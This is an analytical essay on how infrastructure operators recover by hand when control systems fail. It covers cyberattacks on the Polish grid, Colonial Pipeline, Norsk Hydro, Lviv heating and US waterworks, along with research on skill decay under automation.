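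A crew may have to wait at the site for instructions if the mobile network is overloaded. A wait of 15 minutes per visit would add 2.5 hours to the three-crew recovery and 45 minutes to the ten-crew recovery.

Some sites also need someone to stay after the switching, to read meters or operate the equipment again later. If one of three crews has to stay at its first site, the other two need 14 more rounds to visit the remaining 27, and the recovery takes 18.75 hours. If all three have to stay, the recovery stops after three sites. Leaving a meter reader behind, as some of the American companies planned, would free the crews to move on.

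Even short visits can make a recovery slow when many machines need one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start could not reliably download the correction. At many machines, someone had to restart the computer in a special mode and delete a file. This took minutes per machine, yet six days passed before CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again. Many of these computers were in offices and airports with people close by, so the delay came less from travel than from the number of machines and the shortage of people with the access and knowledge to fix them.

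### Poland, 29 December 2025

A year and a half later, on 29 December 2025, attackers disabled control equipment at unstaffed energy sites across Poland. They struck in the morning and afternoon, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures. Their targets included wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity.

CERT Polska first counted at least 30 affected farms and later referred to more than 30 grid connection substations. Tomasz Szała of Mikronika, which made some of the damaged controllers, said in a talk in Poznań in June that there had been more farms than the first count showed (Szała, 2026, *Cyberbezpieczeństwo infrastruktury krytycznej*).

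The attackers corrupted the software of some RTUs so that they restarted endlessly, and erased the files of others. They reset the converters that link older equipment to the network, then changed their passwords and addresses, which CERT Polska believes was meant to delay the recovery. At some substations they wiped the computer that ran the local screen, and in two cases they disabled a protective relay. A worker sent to one of these sites might therefore have had to check the protection before using the controls on the equipment itself.

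The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. Szała says the attackers could have switched the sites off but did not.

Officials disagreed about how close Poland came to a blackout. In The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*, Digital Affairs Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski called it "very close", while Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. CERT Polska's technical report supports Tusk on the farms, finding that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped generating. CERT Polska's head, Marcin Dudek, told reporters that an attack on more and larger plants could have affected stability, according to the Associated Press' *Poland faced a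 surge in cyberattacks in 2025*.

CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that the FBI associates with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while the security company ESET suspected a group tied to Russian military intelligence. In July 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB for the attack (SC Media, *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB*, 2026).

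There seems to be no public figure for how long the substations took to recover. The distribution companies probably know, since their SCADA logs should record when each site came back. The reported damage suggests that repair was slow at some sites. In SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*, Phil Tonkin of Dragos says that engineers had developed a way to repair the RTUs, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field. Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites* describes the disabled RTUs as beyond repair.

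Replacing a device takes much longer than the 30 minutes assumed earlier. If each of 30 sites needed three hours of work and 45 minutes of travel, ten crews would take a little over 11 hours and three crews would take 37.5 hours, provided that every crew arrived with a working spare. A company that normally replaces one RTU at a time is unlikely to have 30 in stock. The sites belonged to several companies, which could have sent out crews at the same time but may have had to compete for the same few specialists. Szała lists a shortage of skilled people and missing documentation among the main security weaknesses of Polish renewable sites, and both would also slow repairs.

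### The heat plant with staff on site

At the larger of the two heat plants, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software blocked the attackers' attempt to destroy data. According to Szała, about 100 workstations were affected. The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attack on it became public only in August, through CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

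The attackers were active in the smaller plant's network from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. At around 7:00 they stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Operators began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the PLCs to factory settings, which removed the lock, and reloaded saved copies of the control programs. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* calls the outage short but does not give its length, and reports that no customer lost heat or electricity.

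The operators did not know they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, and the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. So they started repairs without first removing the intruders, who stayed in the network for more than two and a half hours after the recovery began and might have been able to stop the PLCs again. Resetting the PLCs also erased their logs, which the manufacturer could not recover, and the investigation took more than three months. If the staff had suspected an attack, they might have disconnected the network or preserved the evidence first, and the plant would probably have been out of action for longer.

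In this case, the operators on site recovered quickly by restoring the automation rather than running the plant by hand. They could do this because they had usable backups.

### Did having staff on site make the difference?

Having staff on site certainly helped at the heat plant. If the nearest qualified person had been 45 minutes away and had left as soon as the turbine stopped, work would have begun at about 7:45 at the earliest. If that person had also needed the same half hour to diagnose the fault after arriving, it would have begun at about 8:15. Travel would therefore have added about 15 to 45 minutes at this one site. A delay of many hours requires several sites to be waiting for the same staff, which the owners of the wind and solar farms may have faced but the heat plant did not.

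Comparing the plant's recovery with the substations' cannot show how much slower the substations were, partly because their recovery time is unknown. Repairs were also more urgent at the plant, which had stopped a turbine in freezing weather, than at the wind farms, which were still producing electricity. The farms' owners could reasonably have waited for better roads or spare parts, so a long repair there might reflect that choice more than a shortage of crews.

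The damage also differed. The PLCs at the plant worked again after a reset, while many of the RTUs at the substations had lost the software they needed to start. The attackers left one controller at the plant in a similar condition by damaging the part of its storage it needed to start, and it still did not start after the staff tried a factory reset.

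## What happened when pipelines, factories and waterworks lost their controls?

At the smaller Polish heat plant, operators restored the turbine by reloading its automation rather than running it manually. Colonial Pipeline also chose to repair its computers first after a cyberattack in May 2021, but its main lines were shut down for more than five days during the repairs. Crews ran a few lines manually in that time, and the company published enough figures to estimate how much service this preserved.

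Colonial carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel through 5,500 miles of pipeline to 260 delivery points between Texas and New Jersey. It supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Until that week, it had never shut down the whole system for more than a couple of hours.

### Fifteen minutes to stop, five and a half days to restart

The attackers hit Colonial's office IT with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. A month later, investigators had still found no sign that the attackers had entered the OT, but nobody at the company could know that on the first morning. Chief executive Joseph Blount told senators that even a one percent chance of intruders in the control system was reason enough to shut down, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats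 to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

Staff discovered the attack at 5 a.m. on 7 May, began the shutdown at 5:55 and finished it by 6:10, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021). Colonial therefore gave up its controls as a precaution. The control room could presumably still operate the pumps and valves during those 15 minutes, so the speed of the shutdown is little evidence of how fast people could have done it by hand.

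The dated bulletins in Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update* show how service came back.

| May 2021 | What Colonial was running |
|---|---|
| 7 May, 6:10 a.m. | Nothing |
| 9 May, 5:10 p.m. | Some laterals, the short branches between terminals and delivery points |
| 10 May, 7:50 p.m. | Line 4, from North Carolina to Maryland, by hand, as well as some laterals |
| 11 May, 5:15 p.m. | More laterals by hand |
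| 12 May, 5 p.m. | Restart of the whole system begins |
| 13 May, 4:40 p.m. | Deliveries to every market |
| 17 May, 5:25 p.m. | Normal volumes |

By the evening of 11 May, Colonial had delivered about 41 million gallons since the shutdown. It normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so it would have delivered roughly 446 million in those four and a half days. Manual operation maintained at most about 9 percent of normal service, since some of the 41 million gallons may have come directly from terminal storage.

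The contribution of manual deliveries looks even smaller when measured by the area under a resilience curve. If flow rose steadily from nothing on 12 May to normal on 17 May, the equivalent of about eight days of full service was lost, and the 41 million gallons delivered manually made up for 0.4 of a day. Flow probably recovered faster, but even if it had returned to normal as soon as the restart began, the loss would have been nearly five and a half days, and manual deliveries would have offset less than a tenth of it.

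Field crews probably saved more time with another manual job, reading pressure gauges at the stations while the control system was out of use. Colonial kept the idle lines under pressure, and Blount testified that this let it restart much sooner. More than 50 other people walked and drove about 5,000 miles of the route each day, because the company also had to rule out a physical attack. That averages up to 100 miles per person per day, so they must have driven most of it.

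After the shutdown, panic buying emptied many filling stations before the fuel in the supply chain had run out. Senator Josh Hawley put the number without fuel at nearly 16,000. The government let tanker drivers work longer hours, and several states let trucks carry more, so drivers did part of the pipeline's work by road.

### Why the main lines were harder

A lateral is a short pipe with a tank at one end and a customer at the other. A worker at each end can open the valves, start a pump and agree by telephone when to stop. Line 4 is longer, and Colonial counts it among its four main lines, so its crews showed they could run at least one main line by hand, though only "while existing inventory is available", in the company's words.

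That inventory came from Lines 1 and 2, which were still shut. S&P Global reports that Line 1 carries 1.5 million barrels of gasoline a day and Line 2 carries 1.16 million barrels of diesel and similar fuels, and that both end in Greensboro, where Line 4 begins. Once the tanks at Greensboro were empty, Line 4 would have had no fuel to move, however skilled its operators were. The roughly 967,000 barrels Colonial had delivered by 11 May equal less than nine hours of flow through Lines 1 and 2.

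Running Lines 1 and 2 by hand would have meant coordinating pump stations over hundreds of miles. If one station slows down while the station upstream keeps pumping, pressure builds up between them. Controllers normally adjust both stations from the control room, and they watch for leaks by comparing the flow entering and leaving each section. Without the control system, someone would have had to collect those readings from every station by voice and compare them on paper. Controllers in Colonial's 11 control rooms would have had to agree on each change.

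Another difficulty is that different fuels travel through the same pipe in batches, one directly behind another, and mix a little where they meet. Workers at a terminal have to switch the flow to another tank when the boundary between batches arrives. Line 1 carries about 1,040 barrels a minute at its full rate, so a switch made ten minutes late would send more than 10,000 barrels into the wrong tank. A terminal can downgrade or reprocess contaminated gasoline, but it can't pump contaminated jet fuel into aircraft.

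A manual restart would at least not have had to wait for fuel to travel the whole distance, because the pipes were still full and pumping at one end pushes out the fuel already beside the terminals. At the usual speed of three to five miles an hour (S&P Global, 2021), a batch takes eight to 14 days to cover 1,000 miles. Colonial delivered to every market within a day of restarting, though the wider supply chain took longer to catch up.

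Hawley asked Blount whether the company could run the pipeline manually. Blount replied that the operations team had discussed running the whole system that way and concluded that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker. He added that many of the people who used to run Colonial and other infrastructure by hand "are retiring or they are gone". Colonial still had the last of that generation, and he credited them with what the company had managed to do.

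Blount had an interest in defending the choice, and nobody measured how long the alternative would have taken. Still, the choice was reasonable for a company with good backups and little preparation for running the whole system manually. A company that had rehearsed a manual run might have chosen differently. The repair also covered only what the pipeline needed. Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems in the week of the hearing, a month after the attack, and Blount expected the rest to take months.

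### Does the law require a pipeline to run by hand?

The federal regulator thought that Colonial should have prepared better. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) requires operators of oil and fuel pipelines to have an internal communication plan that provides "adequate means for manual operation of the pipeline", and to test it every calendar year. In May 2022 it accused Colonial of failing to do this at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. It proposed penalties of nearly $1 million, including $846,300 for this alleged failure.

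PHMSA argued that Colonial's "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart could have endangered the pipeline and delayed its return to service, worsening the shortage. Colonial replied that the agency's guidance allows an operator to plan for a controlled shutdown alone. On that reading, a company could comply by showing that its staff can talk one another through a safe shutdown, whereas PHMSA would also require them to be ready to restart the pipeline.

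The law firm Vinson & Elkins took the industry's side in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The firm points out that the rule requires a communication plan but does not say that a company must be able to run a complex pipeline without SCADA. It doubts that this is practicable and warns that a penalty would discourage companies from shutting down when an attacker might be about to take over.

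The first objection is right about the wording, but it doesn't rebut the charge that Colonial had failed to test the plan it was supposed to have. The warning about discouraging shutdowns is weaker because it assumes that running the pipeline always means using a control system that intruders may have entered. Manual operation is meant to disconnect that system and leave people in charge at the stations. Colonial ran its laterals and Line 4 this way during the same week.

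PHMSA's claim about the delay is also hard to support. A tested plan would probably have restarted the laterals before the weekend, but with the main lines shut, crews would have emptied the same tanks sooner and delivered little more fuel in total. To shorten the interruption substantially, the plan would have had to let crews run Lines 1 and 2 by hand. That takes staff and practice, which even a well-tested list of telephone contacts doesn't provide.

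The notice made allegations, which a company can contest, and PHMSA's proposed penalty becomes binding only through a final order. The notice alone therefore doesn't establish whether "manual operation" in the rule includes a restart. The difference between running and restarting matters beyond pipelines, because people can often keep a plant running manually even if they couldn't have started it that way.

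### Norsk Hydro kept its smelters running

A similar attack hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, on 19 March 2019. Ransomware spread to about 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries. Hydro disconnected its plants from the company network, told staff to switch to manual procedures where they could, and did not pay the ransom.

How much each plant could still produce depended on its product. The power stations, the bauxite mine and the alumina refinery ran normally, and so did the smelters, though with more manual work. A smelter makes the same metal every day in rows of electrically heated cells, so its operators can keep working for some time without knowing who has ordered the metal. They also have a strong reason not to stop, since metal that freezes in the cells can take months to clear.

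The plants that shape aluminium for customers did much worse. An extrusion press forces a hot block of metal through a die to make products such as window frames or car parts. The presses were undamaged, but staff needed the order system to look up which die and alloy to use, what length to cut each piece and where to send it. Hydro's extrusion division ran at about half its normal output in the first days. A week after the attack it was back to 70 to 80 percent, except for the unit making building parts, which was still almost at a standstill.

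Workers used printed orders and paper notes to get that far, and at some plants retired colleagues came back to help run the lines as they had before computers. Their return fits Blount's remark about Colonial, but nobody at either company measured how much output depended on the older workers. Hydro's IT staff were also restoring computers from backups that week, so improvements in manual work don't fully explain the rise from 50 percent.

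Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner, roughly 65 to 75 million dollars, most of it in the extrusion business. Some sites ran manually for weeks. They were limited mostly by a lack of clerical information, much of which Hydro could have kept on paper or on a separate computer at little expense.

Colonial could not have spread its losses as Hydro did, because its lines feed one another. Hydro's plants are separate, so a smelter in one country can keep casting metal when a press in another stops.

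### Two days without heat in Lviv

In January 2024, attackers interfered directly with the controllers of the district heating system in Lviv, in western Ukraine. The system pipes hot water from central plants to apartment blocks. More than 600 buildings lost heating and hot water in sub-zero weather, and the repair took almost 48 hours.

Dragos, which described the attack publicly that July, found that the attackers made the controllers report false measurements rather than trying to destroy them. The system therefore acted on wrong temperatures and sent out water that was too cold. The attackers also replaced the controllers' software with an older version that the company's monitoring could not read, so operators lost their view of many sites at the same time as they were getting false readings.

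A worker with a thermometer and a valve key can in principle set the flow at a heating substation. To do this in Lviv, the company first had to realise that the readings were false, then reach each substation and repeat the adjustment as the weather changed. Dragos's account covers the repair of the controllers but gives no figure for heat delivered by hand, so we can't use Lviv to measure how well manual operation works. The case does show how long a service can stay down when the equipment is physically intact.

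Buildings give the crews some time. A simple model of an unheated building is

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + starting difference × e^(−t / τ)

where t is the time since the heating stopped and τ is the number of hours the building takes to lose 63 percent of its excess warmth. Suppose τ is 60 hours, a plausible value for a heavy apartment block, with 20 degrees Celsius indoors and minus 5 outside. After six hours the rooms have cooled to about 18 degrees, which most people would barely notice. After 48 hours they are at about 6 degrees, before counting electric heaters and the warmth of the residents. Hand adjustment on the first evening would have prevented nearly all the hardship, even if it had been crude.

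### Danish companies cut themselves off

In May 2023 attackers broke into 22 Danish energy companies, many of them small local suppliers of heat and power. They got in through the firewalls that separate the companies' networks from the internet. SektorCERT, the sector's shared security centre, detected the intrusions, and customers did not lose supply.

Several of the companies disconnected from the internet and kept operating in what SektorCERT calls island mode. The term here means a computer network cut off from the outside, not an electrical island. Pumps, boilers and controllers inside the plant exchanged messages as usual, so staff had to replace only the connections to the outside.

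One company could no longer monitor three of its remote sites, so its employees had to drive out and run them by hand. The number of workers and the distances they had to drive would have limited how long it could keep this up. A company that relies on a supplier's engineers to log in remotely also loses their help when it disconnects.

Of the companies described here, the Danish ones kept nearly all their automation, lost the least service and needed the least manual work. A company that designs its network so it can cut outside links without stopping the plant may avoid most of the manual operation that Colonial and Hydro needed.

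### Waterworks in 2026

Manual operation is a more familiar fallback in waterworks, and a recent series of attacks in the United States tested it at many utilities at once. Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* reports that attackers targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota in the last week of July 2026. From 27 July, utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI.

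Lyngaas (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, that some utilities had taken their systems offline and switched to manual mode, and that some had told residents to boil their water. The next day Michigan disclosed attacks on nine systems. An official there said all nine were operating "safely", according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

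The attacks had a precedent in November 2023, when a group that US agencies tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards disabled a PLC at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Workers there ran the pumps by hand without interrupting the water supply. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that investigators also suspect Iran-linked groups in the 2026 campaign, and that it has strengthened calls for stricter oversight and more funding of water utilities.

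These early reports don't give the volume of water that utilities kept supplying or the number of days they ran by hand. Many small systems could probably keep the taps running this way for a long time, because a water tower stores hours of supply. Suppose a town uses 40,000 gallons an hour, its tower holds 500,000 usable gallons and its pump delivers 80,000 gallons an hour. The tower would last twelve and a half hours with the pump off and refill in the same time with it on, so one worker could supply the town by visiting the pump about twice a day to start or stop it.

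The margin shrinks in a heatwave. If the town's use doubles to 80,000 gallons an hour, a full tower lasts only six and a quarter hours with the pump off, and the pump can only match demand once it is back on. If a worker arrives late and the tower is half empty, it will not refill until demand falls in the evening. A utility with a dozen wells and towers must also send workers from site to site, which slows them as it slows substation crews, and it usually has far fewer employees.

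Treatment needs closer attention than pumping. The operator has to sample the water, measure the chlorine and adjust the dose by hand, then repeat this when the flow changes. If the pressure has dropped, or if nobody can confirm that disinfection has worked, the utility may tell people to boil the water. It is then delivering the normal volume of water, but the water is no longer safe to drink straight from the tap. A resilience curve that measures only volume would not show this, so a waterworks needs one curve for quantity and another for quality.

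### Keeping going, starting again and stopping

The cases ask different things of the people involved, which is why a single percentage for "manual capacity" would mislead.

| Case | Service kept | How long people worked by hand | What limited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial's pipelines, 2021 | At most 9 percent of normal volume | At least three days | Fuel in storage, with the supplying lines shut |
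| Hydro's smelters, 2019 | Close to normal | Weeks at some sites | Extra labour |
| Hydro's extrusion plants, 2019 | About 50 percent at first, 70 to 80 percent after a week | Weeks at some sites | Order information |
| Lviv's district heating, 2024 | None in more than 600 buildings | Not reported; repair took almost 48 hours | False readings and lost view |
| Danish energy companies, 2023 | Normal supply | Not reported | Staff for remote sites |
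| US waterworks, 2026 | Michigan's systems operating safely; boil-water notices elsewhere | Not reported | Probably staff and water testing |

People did best at keeping a process running. Hydro's smelters were already making metal when the computers failed, and the water towers already held water. Staff had to notice and correct slow changes, and they usually had time to try again if a correction was imperfect. Local automation generally still handled the faster work.

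Restarting a system takes more people and information than keeping it running. Every section has to reach the right state in the right order, and the operator doesn't yet have a stable flow to judge by. Colonial's crews could start short lines because few people had to agree on each step, but they did not try to start the two largest lines.

A company that can do neither should still be able to stop its equipment safely by hand. Staff have the least time to act in a shutdown, because it may have to begin without warning and at every site at once. A mistake can also cause damage that makes the restart take longer. Under Colonial's reading of the PHMSA rule, shutdown would be the only manual operation a pipeline company had to plan for. The 2021 attack did not show whether Colonial's staff could do even that without working controls.

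On 6 January 2025, a power cut that involved no attacker stopped the water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia. The backup batteries for its computers and valves also failed, and the filter valves stayed open. Water kept flowing through them into the lower levels of the plant and flooded pumps and electrical equipment before workers could stop it. Even with the power back, crews had to pump out the building and repair the equipment before they could restore the water supply. Residents had to boil their water until 11 January. If the valves had closed automatically when the power failed, or if enough workers had been there to close them, the plant would not have flooded and staff could have begun restarting it as soon as the power came back.

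## Do operators keep the skill to run systems without automation?

Colonial's chief executive credited the company's manual deliveries in 2021 to its last employees who had run pipelines by hand. People hired after a company automates may never run its systems by hand, and those who have can lose the skill if they don't use it. Psychologists have studied this kind of loss for more than a century, mostly in students, soldiers, medical staff and pilots, but they have rarely tested people who run infrastructure.

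### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, is the best-known account of the problem. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

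Operators of automated systems normally control very little, so their skills deteriorate. When they do have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and they need to take unusual actions under pressure. This requires more skill than routine manual control did, but the operators now have less. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

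She discusses three abilities separately, starting with manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who is out of practice may overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether odd readings come from a plant fault or from the last adjustment.

To diagnose a fault, operators need long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. They recall it more easily if they use it often, and they build it mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute.

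Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge calls this knowledge "working storage". Operators of manually run plants came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has no such time, and earlier training cannot supply information about the plant's current state. In a long manual recovery, a company could overlap shifts to give incoming operators this time. Half an hour of overlap on a 12-hour shift would add about 4 percent to staff hours.

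Watching screens does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Keeping a log helps less than one might expect, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She tells the story to show how much skill matters to workers. Those operators were presumably better prepared than most for an automation failure.

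Bainbridge relied on other researchers' experiments and did not measure how quickly plant operators lose their skills. Her argument applies less to line crews, who switch equipment at the device during maintenance and after storms, whether or not SCADA is working. Dispatchers' manual skills are probably more at risk, because they rarely work without their screens and the control-room failures in NERC's records lasted little more than an hour on average. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the problems Bainbridge described remain.

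### How quickly unused skills fade

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on skills that people had learned and then not used. They found almost no loss within a day and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more, according to *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then perform worse than about 92 percent of the group did at the end of training.

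The figure for a year or more is often used, but the evidence for it is limited. Tatel's table of the 1998 results lists only three data points beyond a year, from 275 people, and shows a slightly smaller loss of 1.27. About half of all the results came from gaps of a week or less.

Tatel collected a much larger set of studies, limited to skills that involve physical movement. The later journal article, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports. After about 6.5 months without using a skill, people had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months they had lost half of the speed. If this holds for switching, workers who return to a substation after half a year may be nearly as quick as before but make more mistakes, which are worse than slowness in high-voltage work.

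In *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, Wang (2010) looked only at workplace-relevant training and found a smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results. The loss did not grow steadily with the time without practice. A company therefore can't use a single curve to determine how often its dispatchers need practice.

Relearning a skill usually takes less time than learning it. Tatel describes an experimenter who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained for 11 days. This experimenter and other early ones lost some of their skill but regained it in less time than they had first needed. Crews could likewise regain skill as they work through a recovery that lasts weeks, but this would help little on the first night.

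### Restarting a simulated waste-water plant

Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum has studied a task much closer to infrastructure work, starting up a plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) report three experiments with 240 engineering students and a computer simulation of such a plant. They analysed data from 226 of the students.

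The students trained for two hours. To start the plant, they had to open valves and turn on heaters in the right order, waiting between steps for tanks to reach set levels. In the first experiment, the order was always the same. In the second, the last steps depended on a temperature reading. In the third, students had to carry out another, shorter sequence at the same time.

A week later, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. One group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another tried it once without the manual, after reading that a town's water supply depended on them. A third did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. Two weeks after the original training, all the students had to start the plant without help.

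| Refresher | Mistakes, fixed order | Mistakes, order depends on a reading | Mistakes, two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| One attempt without the manual | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Four practice runs with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |

At the end of training, the groups of students had made, on average, between 11 and 27 percent of the mistakes they could have made. Output fell even more sharply. In the third experiment, students without a refresher went from producing about 490 litres of purified gas to 44.

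Part of that fall comes from the scoring. Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four runs at the end of training with the first run two weeks later, and a first run is usually worse than a best one. They scored every group the same way, so this doesn't affect the comparison between refreshers.

When Frank and Kluge combined the experiments, practice clearly reduced mistakes the most. But the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so the advantage may come from the extra runs. When the order of steps depended on a reading, the refreshers taken together did not significantly improve performance on the main task compared with no refresher. Such conditional steps are common in a real restart, where the next switching operation depends on a voltage someone just read out.

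These students had two hours of experience and had never run a plant. Operators with years of practice should forget more slowly, though Frank and Kluge caution that experience does not fully prevent skill loss. The students also went only two weeks without practice, while dispatchers may go years without running their grid by telephone.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Pilots are a better model for experienced operators because they are professionals who supervise automation for most of their working day. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

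The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. As they approached the airport area, they strayed from 4 of 48 assigned speeds on autopilot, 11 when steering by hand with computed guidance, and 7 when steering by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the guidance off. The pilots struggled in the busiest phase, an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the manual conditions.

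The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the route, so the pilots had to use radio beacons and paper charts, which none of them had practised recently. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the flight without a significant error. The others tended to lose track of where they were on the chart and what came next.

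Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the faults. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing. However, the study had only 16 pilots, and the weaker ones may simply have found it harder to concentrate.

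The study shows which tasks experienced people find hard without automation. It can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because it has no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had kept practising. A dispatcher in a manual restart has much the same problems as the pilots: keeping their place on a paper diagram and deciding which of two conflicting readings to believe. A worker who turns a breaker switch has an easier task to remember, if someone else has worked out which breaker to operate.

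### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can also affect how people handle a failure long before their skills fade. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

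Their evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Routine performance rose with the degree of automation (average rank correlation 0.51). In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed completely, performance fell as automation increased (correlation −0.34). The negative correlation was much stronger, at −0.90, where the more automated version chose actions as well as analysing information. But that figure appears to rest on only two experiments, and in most of the 18 the participants were students.

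Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, once manually and with software at three degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling a failure, and it improved their awareness of the plant on the researchers' own measure. They concluded that the lumberjack effect had little to offer designers of complex systems.

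Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned, in a reply to another critic, whether such predictions were practical for complex systems. They argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers should study complex work directly instead of deducing results from laboratory tasks.

Wickens and colleagues point to a more specific difference that may reconcile the two sets of results. In the nuclear study, a valve in the plant failed to close while the software kept working, which on a grid corresponds to a breaker jamming while SCADA is running. In the breakdown experiments, the automation itself stopped, which corresponds to losing SCADA. Good software could plausibly help crews deal with a jammed breaker but leave them worse off when the software fails.

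The awareness measures also differed. Jamieson and Skraaning tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues would have asked what the readings were, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They add that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

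Wickens and colleagues are defending their own model, but the distinction between a failure of the plant and a failure of the automated aid is sound and matters for recovery after a control system fails. They also accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in real control rooms. Researchers could test this by having licensed crews work through a realistic scenario with different amounts of automation, switching off the software halfway through, and timing how long the crews take to stabilise the plant.

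Even that test would provide little evidence about skill loss over years, because people in these experiments had usually learned the task shortly beforehand. Their worse performance after a breakdown mostly reflects a lack of what Bainbridge called working storage, the operator's current picture of the system. An operator who has supervised automation for a decade could lack both that picture and the skill to act on it.

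### Skill loss among people who use AI

Recent studies of AI users raise the same concern. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

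The doctors were still doing colonoscopies throughout, so they were not simply forgetting an unused skill. They may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall. The result applies best to operators who watch for faults on a screen where AI ranks the alarms, and much less to planning a switching sequence or winding a breaker's spring.

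*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning in which 52 mostly junior software engineers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

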